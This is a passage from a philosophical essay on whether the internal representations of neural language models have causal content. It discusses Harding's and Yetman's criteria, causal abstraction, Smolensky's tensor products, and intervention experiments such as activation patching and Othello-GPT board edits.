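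To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the model BERT has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, without changing the results of probes for other properties. If the explanation is right, the model should now give "grammatical" a higher probability. In the toy model, "The key to the cabinets" produces (0, 1) and gives "is" a probability of only 0.27. Subtracting (1, 1) moves the activation to (−1, 0), on the singular side, without changing *x* − *y*. This edit corrects the mistake, raising the probability of "is" to 0.73.

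Patching in an activation from another sentence is a weaker test of error because the researcher has to assume that the model represented the other sentence correctly. Harding points out that such a patch shows what the model would have done in the state it was in for a different sentence, whereas we want to know what it would have done if it had represented this sentence correctly.

### Where Yetman disagrees

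*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman adds that information cannot literally be used, since it "plays no causal role". A system exploits information when its behaviour depends on the state in a way that makes sense given what the state is about. For example, a person exploits the information in a map of Toronto by navigating with it, but not by mopping up milk with it.

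Yetman concedes a good deal to the argument from syntax in his remark about information. On his account, the state causes the behaviour, and we use the content to identify which of the resulting patterns of behaviour to look for.

Yetman calls his account largely complementary to Harding's, but her criteria, unlike his, apply relative to a task. A map of Toronto should explain a person's ability to get from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. He therefore relates representation to feature-related behaviour in general. This makes claims about representation more informative, but an experimenter still needs a task with better and worse outcomes to tell whether an erasure made performance worse.

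Yetman also drops misrepresentation from the list. Like Shea, Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman thinks that neither does so alone. A driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. Someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will fail as reliably as others succeed with it.

These examples show that the effect of accuracy on success depends on how the system uses the state. They count less against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. A theory without a requirement like this has trouble with Fodor's disjunction problem. The toy model's positive sum carries information about whether the subject is plural, but it carries even more about whether the subject is *either plural or a singular noun followed by a distracting plural*. Yetman's conditions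 seem to let the state represent both, and on the second reading it was never wrong about "The key to the cabinets". Harding's correction experiment favours the first reading, because on the second the edit had no mistake to correct.

Yetman then argues that language models do represent things, because some of them generalise in ways that a memorised table of answers could not. In one experiment he describes, Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 examples pairing numerical codes for colours with the colours' names, then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole set of pairings, so that every pairing was new but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. When they scrambled the pairings at random, it scored 13%. The result suggests that the model relied on the structure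 of colour space, which would be a case of Shea's structural correspondence. But the experiment tested only behaviour, so it doesn't show which activations carry that structure.

### Same or different pairs

Harding's tests examine one property at a time, but explaining a whole performance also requires knowing how the represented properties combine. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) addresses this with *causal abstraction*, a relation in which interventions on a detailed system and on a simple model have matching effects.

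Let *L* be a causal model of the detailed system, such as a network, and *H* the simple model. Each consists of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. Run(*L*) is the full set of values that *L*'s variables take when it runs, and *L*~i~ is *L* after an intervention *i*. A function τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and a function ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The relation holds if, for every intervention that ω covers,

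τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or we can translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. Both procedures must give the same values.

Their example is a test that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A simple model of the task is a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1. The variable *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ equals *A*₂, and *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ equals *A*₄. The answer, *C*, is 1 if *B*₁ equals *B*₂.

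Geiger and colleagues also build by hand a small network that does the task. Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair of inputs. For the shapes, one unit computes *A*₁ − *A*₂ and the other *A*₂ − *A*₁, with negative results replaced by 0. Both units are therefore 0 if the shapes match, and one is 1 if they differ. The later layers produce an output above 0 only when exactly one pair is mismatched. To translate the network into the circuit, we set *B*₁ to 1 if the two shape units are equal, *B*₂ to 1 if the two face units are equal, and *C* to 1 if the output is 0.

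The table shows one test of the translation, in which the shapes differ and the faces match. The experimenter replaces the face units' values with those from a run in which the faces differed.

| Run | Shape units | Face units | Network's output | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | above 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Face units replaced | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

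Setting *B*₂ to 0 in the circuit gives the same bottom row, as the equation requires. The circuit is an abstraction of the network because the equation holds for all inputs and all matching interventions.

In a network that researchers trained on the task, no grouping of individual units matched the circuit. A match appeared once they rotated the axes of the activation space, much as the toy model's number direction lies diagonally across its two units. The choice of the translation τ matters a great deal, because without limits on it almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.

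### From causal role to content

The equation doesn't mention content, so Geiger and colleagues assume that the circuit's inputs and output already have it, with *A*₃ and *A*₄ standing for facial expressions and *C* for "yes" or "no". They argue that *B*₂ then represents whether the two faces have the same expression, because of its place in the circuit. *B*₂ carries that information, the circuit uses it to reach the answer, and *B*₂ can be wrong, as when someone sets it to 0 although both faces are smiling. The network's two face units inherit this content because they play the role of *B*₂.

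Most of the content comes from the assumption about what the inputs represent. If they stood for musical notes, the same role would make *B*₂ represent whether two notes were the same. The role determines how *B*₂ is related to the contents of the inputs and outputs, but we need a separate theory of what those contents are. This limitation is modest for a task with faces and shapes, where everyone agrees about what the inputs are. It is more serious for language models, because assuming that the input "keys" means several keys already decides between the toy model and its twin.

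The example also shows why information and use are both needed. Suppose we read 1 on *B*₁ and *B*₂ as "different" instead of "same". The final step would make just as much sense, because it only checks whether the two values are equal. So whether 1 means "same" or "different" depends on which inputs produce a 1, not on what the circuit does with *B*₂.

Misrepresentation is harder to find in a trained network. A network might match the circuit except on one pair of faces. The faces differ, but they put the network into its usual state for matching faces, so it gives the wrong answer. We could say that the network misrepresented the faces as the same, but we could also write a more complicated circuit that treats this pair as an exception and fits the network perfectly. Under that circuit, the state never meant "same" in the ordinary sense, and the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues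 conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some abstractions to others that may be more accurate. They suggest preferring the simpler circuit because it may predict more about new cases, or because the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. If they are right, we can't tell that a network has made a mistake by matching interventions alone.

### If use fixes content, can content explain use?

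Bernache Maldonado distinguishes *input theories*, which fix a state's content by its causes, from *output theories*, which fix it by its effects. Dretske's 1981 theory was an input theory. Bernache Maldonado counts Shea's as an output theory, because a state that merely correlates with something has no content until the system uses it to perform a task. But a state that already helps perform the task does not need content to do so, and he concludes that content, on such theories, is a by-product of the processes it was supposed to explain. Unlike Egan, he grants that the content is real.

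Separating past use from present use would avoid the circle, but the argument from syntax would still apply. On this account, training fixes the content of the toy model's state, and that content then explains what the model does after training. The argument from syntax applies because, by that point, the weights and the activation are enough to determine the verb.

One could also object to the word "by-product". Winning the final makes a team the champion, but becoming champion isn't a further event that the win causes in the way that fire causes smoke. If use gives a state its content in the same way, the content need not be a separate effect with no causal role. The comparison is limited, though, because being the champion does not explain why the team won the final.

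Gładziejewski and Miłkowski offered a more promising reply in 2017. They were defending map-like representations, but their point also applies to the toy model. They distinguished what a system does from whether it succeeds. The table varies the subject's actual number and the number that the state represents.

| Subject | State | Preferred verb | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | is | yes |
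| singular | plural | are | no |
| plural | singular | is | no |
| plural | plural | are | yes |

The preferred verb depends only on the state. Whether that verb is correct depends on whether the state fits the subject, so changing the state affects correctness only by changing the fit. By Woodward's test, the fit is causally relevant to correctness.

Bernache Maldonado answers that the same is true of parts that represent nothing. A bicycle tyre, for example, works best soft on sand and hard on tarmac. Changing the pressure spoils the ride unless the ground changes too, yet nobody thinks the pressure represents the ground. This is right, but the tyre fails Harding's first criterion, because its pressure carries no information about the ground unless something adjusts it to match. A theory that requires both information and fit can therefore exclude the tyre.

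Another problem is that fit differs from content. In the toy model's twin, the state for "keys" has a different content, but the twin still chooses the verb that its community considers correct. This change in content changes what would count as a fit without changing how often the model succeeds. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's reply usefully gives a causal role to the *accuracy* of a state, but it doesn't show that having one content rather than another makes a difference.

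Dretske's later theory offers the best reply, because it places information before use. The toy model's sum varied with the number of the subject before the later layers did anything with it, and this variation helped determine what those layers learned to do. Robert Cummins and his colleagues went further and argued that a network must already have content it does not yet use, because otherwise its early responses could not count as errors for learning to correct. Bernache Maldonado rejects this step, and the training rule supports him. Its error term, *t* − *p*, compares a probability with the next word in the text and does not depend on what the state means. The state carries information before it is used, but that information becomes content only when the state acquires the function of carrying it.

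The reply therefore no longer includes the claim that finished content explains the original wiring, only the claim that information does. We can test that claim, but only by intervening on training, since patching a finished model leaves its weights unchanged. If we fed the toy model's later layers (0, 2) as often after "The key" as after "The keys", and did the same with (−2, 0), the activations and sentences would be the same as before, but the activations would no longer carry information about the subject. The changes to *w* would cancel out, and the model would never learn agreement. The shuffling would also remove the activations' information about the next verb, so we could not use this experiment to determine whether the finished state represents the subject or the next verb.

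## Does the argument from syntax apply to distributed activations?

The argument from syntax began as an argument about symbols. A string like "P and Q" has both a meaning and a shape that a program's rules match, so we can ask which of the two produces an inference. The toy model for subject–verb agreement has nothing quite like this, because its later layers only add two numbers and never detect a "plural" symbol.

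### Rules for units, meanings for patterns

Paul Smolensky built a theory of cognition on this difference in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). Connectionism is the project of explaining minds with neural networks. At what he called the *conceptual level*, we interpret patterns of activity over many units as standing for things like coffee. At the *subconceptual level*, single units receive numbers, combine them and pass on the results. He held that exact rules generally exist only at the subconceptual level, so a rule about concepts, such as "use 'are' after a plural subject", will usually describe a network only approximately.

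David Chalmers used the same difference in 1992 to answer John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle had imagined a man who gives sensible answers in Chinese by following instructions for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them, and concluded that syntax is never enough for meaning. Chalmers replied that in a symbolic program, the rules operate on the same items that we interpret, and each basic symbol is an arbitrary mark. In a distributed network, the rules operate on individual units, but we interpret patterns across many units. These patterns have internal structure, so similar things can be represented by similar patterns. The patterns could therefore have meaning even if no single unit does. This strengthens the case that a network's states have content, but it doesn't show that the content has any effects.

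The two levels do make one premise of the causal argument false in the toy model. In Block's version, internal processors respond to the syntactic forms of representations. This assumes that every meaningful item has a formal type that the processors respond to, much as we recognise the word "keys" in different people's handwriting. In the toy model, the meaningful item is a pattern, but the processing responds to single units.

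A defender can restate the first two premises without symbols:

1. The whole activation, together with the weights, fixes the probability of every output.
2. The activation and the weights could have been the same while the content was different.
The premises that content played no earlier role, and that a property screened off in this way is not a cause, carry over. The conclusion is again that content causes none of the outputs. Smolensky's two levels do not help to resist this version. He accepts that the lower level gives a complete account of the processing, which is all that the first premise requires, and the toy model's twin still supports the second. Anyone who rejected either of the premises that carry over can reject it here for the same reasons.

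The restated argument no longer supports Stich's hope of a psychology written in syntax. A word can occur thousands of times, but in a large model its exact activation changes with context. Smolensky made a similar point about coffee. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it is in a cup, with features like touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a different pattern. Laws about exact activations would therefore almost never apply more than once. To get useful laws, we have to group activations, and the obvious way is by their effects on later layers. In a network trained on English, one of those groups may contain exactly the states that mean "plural".

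The restated argument also contrasts properties at one level with properties at another. This makes it more vulnerable to the objection that it proves too much, because the same contrast could be drawn with the electrical state of the chip, which is at an even lower level.

### Are the parts of a vector really there?

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection to distributed networks. They pointed out that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. They explained this *systematicity* by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can change places. A network that simply added its patterns for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would get the same total for both thoughts.

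Smolensky's solution was the *tensor product representation*. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object. A filler and a role are each a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. To bind them, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the vector for the whole structure as the sum of these products:

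*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r*ₙ,

where ⊗ is the multiplication just described. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). If we leave out the verb, the two sentences come out as follows.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject part | cats: (1, 1, 2, 2) | dogs: (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object part | dogs: (3, −3, 1, −1) | cats: (1, −1, 2, −2) |
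| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums differ, and we can recover each word from them. Averaging the numbers in each pair gives the subject. In "cats chase dogs", the average of 4 and −2 is 1 and the average of 3 and 1 is 2, so the subject is (1, 2), or "cats". Taking half the difference within each pair gives the object, (3, 1), or "dogs". Smolensky called this *unbinding*. It is exact whenever no role vector is a combination of the others.

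Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a sum are never really present. Nobody can write down the sentence "cats chase dogs" without writing down the word "cats", but a network whose four units hold (4, −2, 3, 1) has no units that hold (1, 1, 2, 2). They argued that something absent can't cause anything, so the parts of the sum can't explain systematicity in a network of this kind. They granted that someone could wire a network to handle both sentences, but thought this explained nothing, since one could just as easily wire it to handle only one of them.

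Smolensky conceded in his reply that the step-by-step processing acts on the numbers in the units and never handles the parts as separate objects. He argued that the parts are still useful for explanation, because we need them to say what function the network computes. To illustrate with the example, suppose the next layer reverses the sign of the second and fourth numbers. This turns (4, −2, 3, 1) into (4, 2, 3, −1), so "cats chase dogs" becomes "dogs chase cats". The same step works for any two nouns, although it never extracts a noun. We have to mention subjects and objects to explain why reversing two signs has this effect. Chalmers had trained a network in 1990 to do something comparable, converting its encodings of active sentences directly into encodings of passive ones.

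Smolensky conceded more than he needed to about causes. By the interventionist test, whether a part of the sum has effects depends on how later units use the sum. For example, a later unit might average the first two numbers. With "cats" as the subject, the average is 1. Any noun in the object role adds some number to the first unit and subtracts the same number from the second, so changing the object leaves the average at 1. Changing the subject to "dogs" raises it to 3. The later unit therefore depends on the subject and not the object, even though neither has its own units. This also helps with the worry that (4, −2, 3, 1) is the sum of countless other pairs of vectors, because the later unit responds only to the subject part.

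Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the 4 and the −2 fully determine the average, so the subject part adds nothing to them. That is true, but it is the restated argument from syntax again, and it would apply equally if each part had its own units.

### Which belief did the work?

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion from distributed representation. Suppose Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to read her email and to talk to her research assistant. In everyday psychology, it makes sense to say that on a particular day she went because of the email, even though she also had the other reason. This requires her beliefs to be separate states that can act one at a time.

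Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and each weight helped to produce many answers. They could not identify any part of either network as the belief that dogs have fur, and they thought it made no sense to ask whether that belief had produced a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology describes.

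Their argument is about information stored in the weights, whereas patching and ablation usually change activations, which last for a single forward pass. They considered treating activations as beliefs and objected that a belief can last for years. Even so, overlap alone doesn't show that two contents have no separate effects. If the toy model also used *x* − *y* to choose between "who" and "which", an experimenter could change that choice without changing the verb, though both depend on the same two units. The differences between the two networks' weights are not decisive either, because Schiffman's three small networks also looked unrelated until he aligned them.

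### Regions of activation space

Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 that the vehicles of content in some networks are clusters in activation space. When a network learns to sort inputs into categories, its activations for inputs from the same category often cluster in one region. It can then classify a new example correctly because the new activation falls in the right region. On Shea's view, we need to assign contents to these regions to explain why the network can classify examples that were not in its training data.

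In the toy model, the region for "plural" is the half of the plane where *x* + *y* is positive. It contains (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), so regions provide the repeatable types that exact activations could not. But a syntactic account can use these types as well as a content-based one can, because "the sum is positive" describes the region without mentioning plurality, and the twin network has the same region. The syntactic psychology that Stich wanted could therefore use regions in place of symbols.

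In his later book, Shea also assigns different contents to different parts of a system, which interact in the order that an algorithm requires. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, doubts that brains divide up in this way. He discusses an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the more common colour by looking left or right. Most of the prefrontal cells they recorded responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, which the researchers could separate only by looking for directions in the activity of the whole population. Both motion and colour always affected the population's state, but only the cued feature moved it consistently towards a choice.

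Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for the cue and another that varies with both motion and colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count three vehicles instead, or a single vehicle with three dimensions. He also thinks the system has no separate stages, since the population's state has a position along each of these dimensions at every moment.

Another of Burnston's examples involves screening off. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex seem to represent the value of the option a monkey has chosen. Hunt and colleagues found that this value no longer helped to predict the cells' activity once they accounted for how quickly activity across the population was rising. They concluded that the apparent value signal was a by-product of the population's dynamics. The statistics alone can't exclude the possibility that the value affects the cells by making activity rise faster.

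Burnston still believes in vehicles, and he counts two as distinct if variations in their contents have distinct effects on the system's dynamics and those effects help the system perform its task, even if the vehicles share every cell. An intervention on an activation can test something close to this. His evidence against dividing the system into parts comes largely from methods designed to describe the whole population, which were unlikely to reveal a smaller part that would suffice. In an artificial network, researchers can look for such a part directly.

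### Rotating the activation space

Geiger and colleagues ran such a search on the network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, a task that some psychologists had thought required symbols. No sets of individual units matched the intermediate variables of the symbolic algorithm. After the researchers rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, interventions along the new axes had the effects the algorithm predicted.

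A rotation replaces the original axes with new ones at right angles to each other and keeps all the information. Turning the toy model's axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

*s* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *t* = (*x* − *y*)/√2.

The coordinates of "The key" change from (−2, 0) to about (−1.41, −1.41), and those of "The keys" change from (0, 2) to about (1.41, −1.41). Copying either original unit from "The keys" into "The key" leaves the model favoring neither verb form, but copying *s*, which is the patch along the number direction, changes the verb. An experimenter who tried only the original units would wrongly conclude that the model had no separate variable for number.

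The rotation result answers part of Burnston's challenge, at least for this network. The network had separate variables for the two comparisons, and changing one had the predicted effect on the answer, even though no set of units served as the vehicle for "these two match". However, the researchers had to know which algorithm to look for before they could find these variables.

Not every vehicle is a direction or a region. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same task in which one variable, *D*₁, records whether the shapes match. Another, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies *D*₂. Nothing reads *D*₁, so changing it doesn't affect the answer. To make the circuit act as if the shapes differed, we would have to rewrite the rule for *D*₂ so that it gives "yes" exactly when the faces differ. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the vehicle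 in this circuit is better understood as an operation on the system than as a set of states. Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint seems right about a case like this, because the only state that records whether the shapes match plays no part in producing the answer.

### Patches built from fillers and roles

The rotation result concerns a small network. Zhang and McCoy studied three language models, testing whether tensor products could account for activation patching. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one noun. For example, one prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "linguist", and the other had "actor" in place of "linguist". Each ordinary patch replaced the activation at one layer and one word position with the corresponding activation from the other prompt. The *restoration score* measures how far a patch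 moves the model's behaviour towards its behaviour on the prompt that supplied the activation.

For the constructed patches, they fitted a tensor product formula to the activations at each layer, with the subject, verb and object as roles. They then took the real activation from one prompt and used the formula to calculate the change from "linguist as subject" to "actor as subject". They used the result in place of the activation from running the model on the other prompt. They compared the two kinds of patch at every layer and word position.

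| Model | Correlation between restoration scores | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

Both kinds of patch worked best at the subject in the early layers and at the final word in the late layers. This pattern probably makes the agreement look a little better than it is, because at many other positions neither patch would have had much effect. The constructed patch also starts from a real activation, so the formula only has to supply the difference between two nouns.

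A more important limit is that the constructed patches would work equally well if the model did not separate fillers from roles, and instead had one unstructured vector for "linguist as subject" and another for "actor as subject". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, tested that possibility in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They fitted the formula to a model's activations, leaving out certain combinations of word and role, then tested it on those combinations. If each combination had an unrelated vector, the formula could do no better than chance at matching the new words to the empty places, which is one in six for three new combinations. For GPT-OSS-20B, it did much better than chance on tests with several new combinations in five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic.

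They also edited the parts of activations directly. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" modifying the object and added the vector for "polite" modifying the subject. GPT-OSS-20B should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In a task that required changing sentences to the present tense, moving an adjective gave the right output 98% of the time. Moving a relative clause, which also required a verb to change from singular to plural, worked 96% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average was 90%. When the researchers edited only the activations of the moved words themselves, these moves became much less reliable, so the model seems to spread information about structure over several word positions.

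These edits are good evidence that the parts of a superposed vector can make a difference, but they don't show how the model uses those parts. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model computes a tensor product, and they leave open how later layers process the structure. They also think the structure is only approximate. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS-20B's activation at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of them from the real activations at a middle layer and 96% from the formula's tidier versions of those activations. If the model only approximates the formula, then rules about subjects and objects will be approximate too, as Smolensky held in 1988.

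These results are all compatible with the restated argument from syntax, because every edit to a part also changes the whole activation. They are also compatible with the twin. If a twin community used "linguist" for actors and "actor" for linguists, Zhang and McCoy's patches would get the same restoration scores, but the nouns would refer to different people.

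## Can an intervention change what is represented without changing how it is encoded?

Zhang and McCoy's patch from "linguist" to "actor" and the imagined community that swaps the two words both change whom a sentence is about, but only the patch changes what the model writes. This is because the patch changes the model's internal state without changing what the words mean, while the swap does the reverse.

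An activation affects the output only through the later layers that take it as input. An experimenter can change the activation, those layers, or the surroundings and history that help determine the activation's content. The *encoding* is the pairing of contents with activations. In the toy model, it pairs "plural" with a positive sum and "singular" with a negative one.

| Change to the toy model | Activation | Encoding | Later layers | Content | Probability of "are" |
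|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the number position from "The keys" into "The key" | changes | same | same | changes | 0.12 → 0.88 |
| Reverse the sign of every activation and of the weights that read it, then run "The keys" | changes | changes | change | same | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Reverse only the weights that read the activation, then run "The keys" | same | disputed | change | disputed | 0.88 → 0.12 |
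| Train on the twin community's texts instead, then run "The keys" | same | changes | same | changes | 0.88 → 0.88 |

An encoding pairs activations with contents, so when training on the twin community's texts gives an old activation a new content, the encoding changes too. No experiment can therefore change the content while keeping both the activation and the encoding the same. Patching changes the activation and keeps the encoding. The argument from syntax depends on a case in which the content changes but the activation and the later layers do not.

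### Edits to clauses and number

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues edited a property that affects the verb only indirectly. They gave BERT, a model that fills in missing words, sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". A model that treated the verb as inside the clause would make it agree with "officers" and prefer "are".

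They used iterative null space projection to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then moved the activation's position along each direction to the "inside" side and quadrupled its distance from zero, instead of erasing it. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. The same operation on the toy model's number direction would move "The key" from (−2, 0) to (3, 5), which keeps *x* − *y* at −2.

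In the 12-layer version of BERT, the edit raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit, towards "outside", lowered it by at most 2 points, but the model had little room to improve because its error probability started at only 8%. On sentences the model had originally got wrong, this edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points. Edits along random sets of directions showed no such pattern. Probes could decode clause membership from every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

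The edit made no significant difference in "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", where both nouns are plural and the verb should be "are" whether it lies inside the clause or outside it. A direction that only promoted the wrong verb would have promoted it here too. Ravfogel and colleagues had also found their directions using only past-tense sentences, to keep information about agreement out of them. Yetman quotes Cao's remark that a change to a representation should change behaviour in ways that make sense given its content, and this edit did so. Someone who thinks that only form has effects can correctly reply that the later layers combine the edited numbers with those for the nouns, and that this explains both results. But the researchers used the hypothesis about content to predict which sentences would change.

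Later experiments on grammatical number are larger but more direct. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested ways of finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks. In one, a model reads "The author near the senators" and the experimenter moves its activation towards the one for "The authors near the senators". If **b** and **s** are the two activations and **a** is a direction of length 1, the edited activation is

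**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**,

which is the patch along a single direction from the toy model. They scored each edit by how far it shifted the odds between the verbs:

log [ P(is)/P(are) before the edit × P(are)/P(is) after it ].

Patching grammatical number into "The key" scores 4 in the toy model, because the odds are e² to 1 for "is" before the patch and e² to 1 for "are" after it. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the average score over all tasks was 0.03 for random directions, 3.66 for directions taken from linear probes, and 10.74 for directions trained to produce the other answer.

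The highest score isn't necessarily the best evidence about grammatical number, because training a direction to change the answer can also make a model follow arbitrary rules that it never learned. When Arora and colleagues adjusted for this, the trained directions scored 3.34 and the probes scored 4.24. The edit also doesn't show whether the direction represents a plural subject or an upcoming plural verb, since it would produce "are" in either case.

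*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) helps with this ambiguity by using the same kind of edit. In "I know who the man likes", "who" is the object of "likes", so the sentence can end there. Linguists call "who" a *filler* and the empty place after the verb a *gap*. "I know that the man likes" has no filler and still needs an object, such as "him". The researchers learned a direction from pairs like this and used it to make the model predict a gap where the sentence had none.

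They tried this with seven constructions, learning a direction from six and testing it on the seventh. The word or punctuation mark that shows the gap differs between constructions. It is a full stop after "I know who the man likes", a question mark after "Who did the man like", and "was" after "Who the man liked". A direction that only promoted full stops would therefore transfer poorly. In one-clause sentences, transfer between the constructions was significantly stronger than in two control tasks at every word position. One control had the same possible next words as some of the constructions but no gap.

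The transfer was only partial. It was weaker when the filler changed from "who" to "what", and directions learned from single-clause sentences worked poorly across a clause boundary. These scores fit the view that the models represent a single property, *there is a gap*, and encode it a little differently in each context, but they equally fit the view that the models represent several related properties in similar ways. How uniform the encoding is therefore depends partly on which content the theorist chooses. Egan would expect this and let the purpose of the study decide. An interventionist can accept the broad property as a cause wherever its effects are uniform enough. Someone who thinks of content as information would look at training. Boguraev and colleagues found that rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and they suggest that the models handle these with mechanisms learned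 from common ones.

### Editing a board

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose a row reads *empty, white, white, black* and it is black's turn. Black may play on the empty square. If the disc next to that square were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped discs in another direction.

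Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5", with no board or rules. The model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version without any of the games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, which memorised lists of moves can't explain.

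They then trained non-linear probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. This doesn't show that the model tracks the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from that list, using rules it learned during its own training. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats this worry about non-linear probes.

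Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe decoded a different state for one chosen square, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the board with that square changed to the model's top *N* moves. They counted both the illegal moves in the top *N* and the legal moves missing from it, so every wrong move counts as two errors.

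| Edited board | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A legal game could reach it | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| No legal game could reach it | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An average of 0.12 errors means about one wrong move for every 17 boards. The unreachable boards are the best evidence against the worry about the probe. If the activations held only a list of moves and the later layers worked from that list, changing the board to an unreachable one could not switch the model to another legal list, because no legal list produces such a board. Yet the model chose the right moves for these boards at least as accurately as for the reachable ones.

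Legal games never lead to these boards, so training can't have given the whole activation the function of indicating one. But parts of the activation can have acquired the function of indicating the states of individual squares, because each of those states occurred in millions of games. A theory that treats content as information should therefore assign contents to the parts and let the content of the whole depend on them, much as a new sentence gets its meaning from familiar words.

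In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed a disc and the next layer changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit before it lasted. The network still had the earlier moves and could recompute the square from them. Geiger and colleagues suggested that a larger system's tendency to correct a state may help to show that the state was wrong, and the restored disc looks like a small example of this. However, the layer would also change the disc back if it simply added up numbers from several places, most of which the experimenters had not edited.

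Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take the edits to confirm that the board representations have a causal role. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story. Something calls out legal moves for your game, and you discover that it has two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. If you moved a seed and the next call changed to fit, you would have good evidence that the seeds guide the calls. Schweizer could accept this as calibration, and Egan would treat "this seed stands for a white disc" as a gloss. Neither would predict a different result from the one Li and colleagues found.

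### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which can only use directions, but their error rate never fell below 20%. They concluded that the model encodes the board in a non-linear format. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly on the same model.

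| Labels for each square | Probe | Best accuracy | Average errors after edits that flip a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% | – |
| black, white, empty | non-linear | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% | 0.10 |

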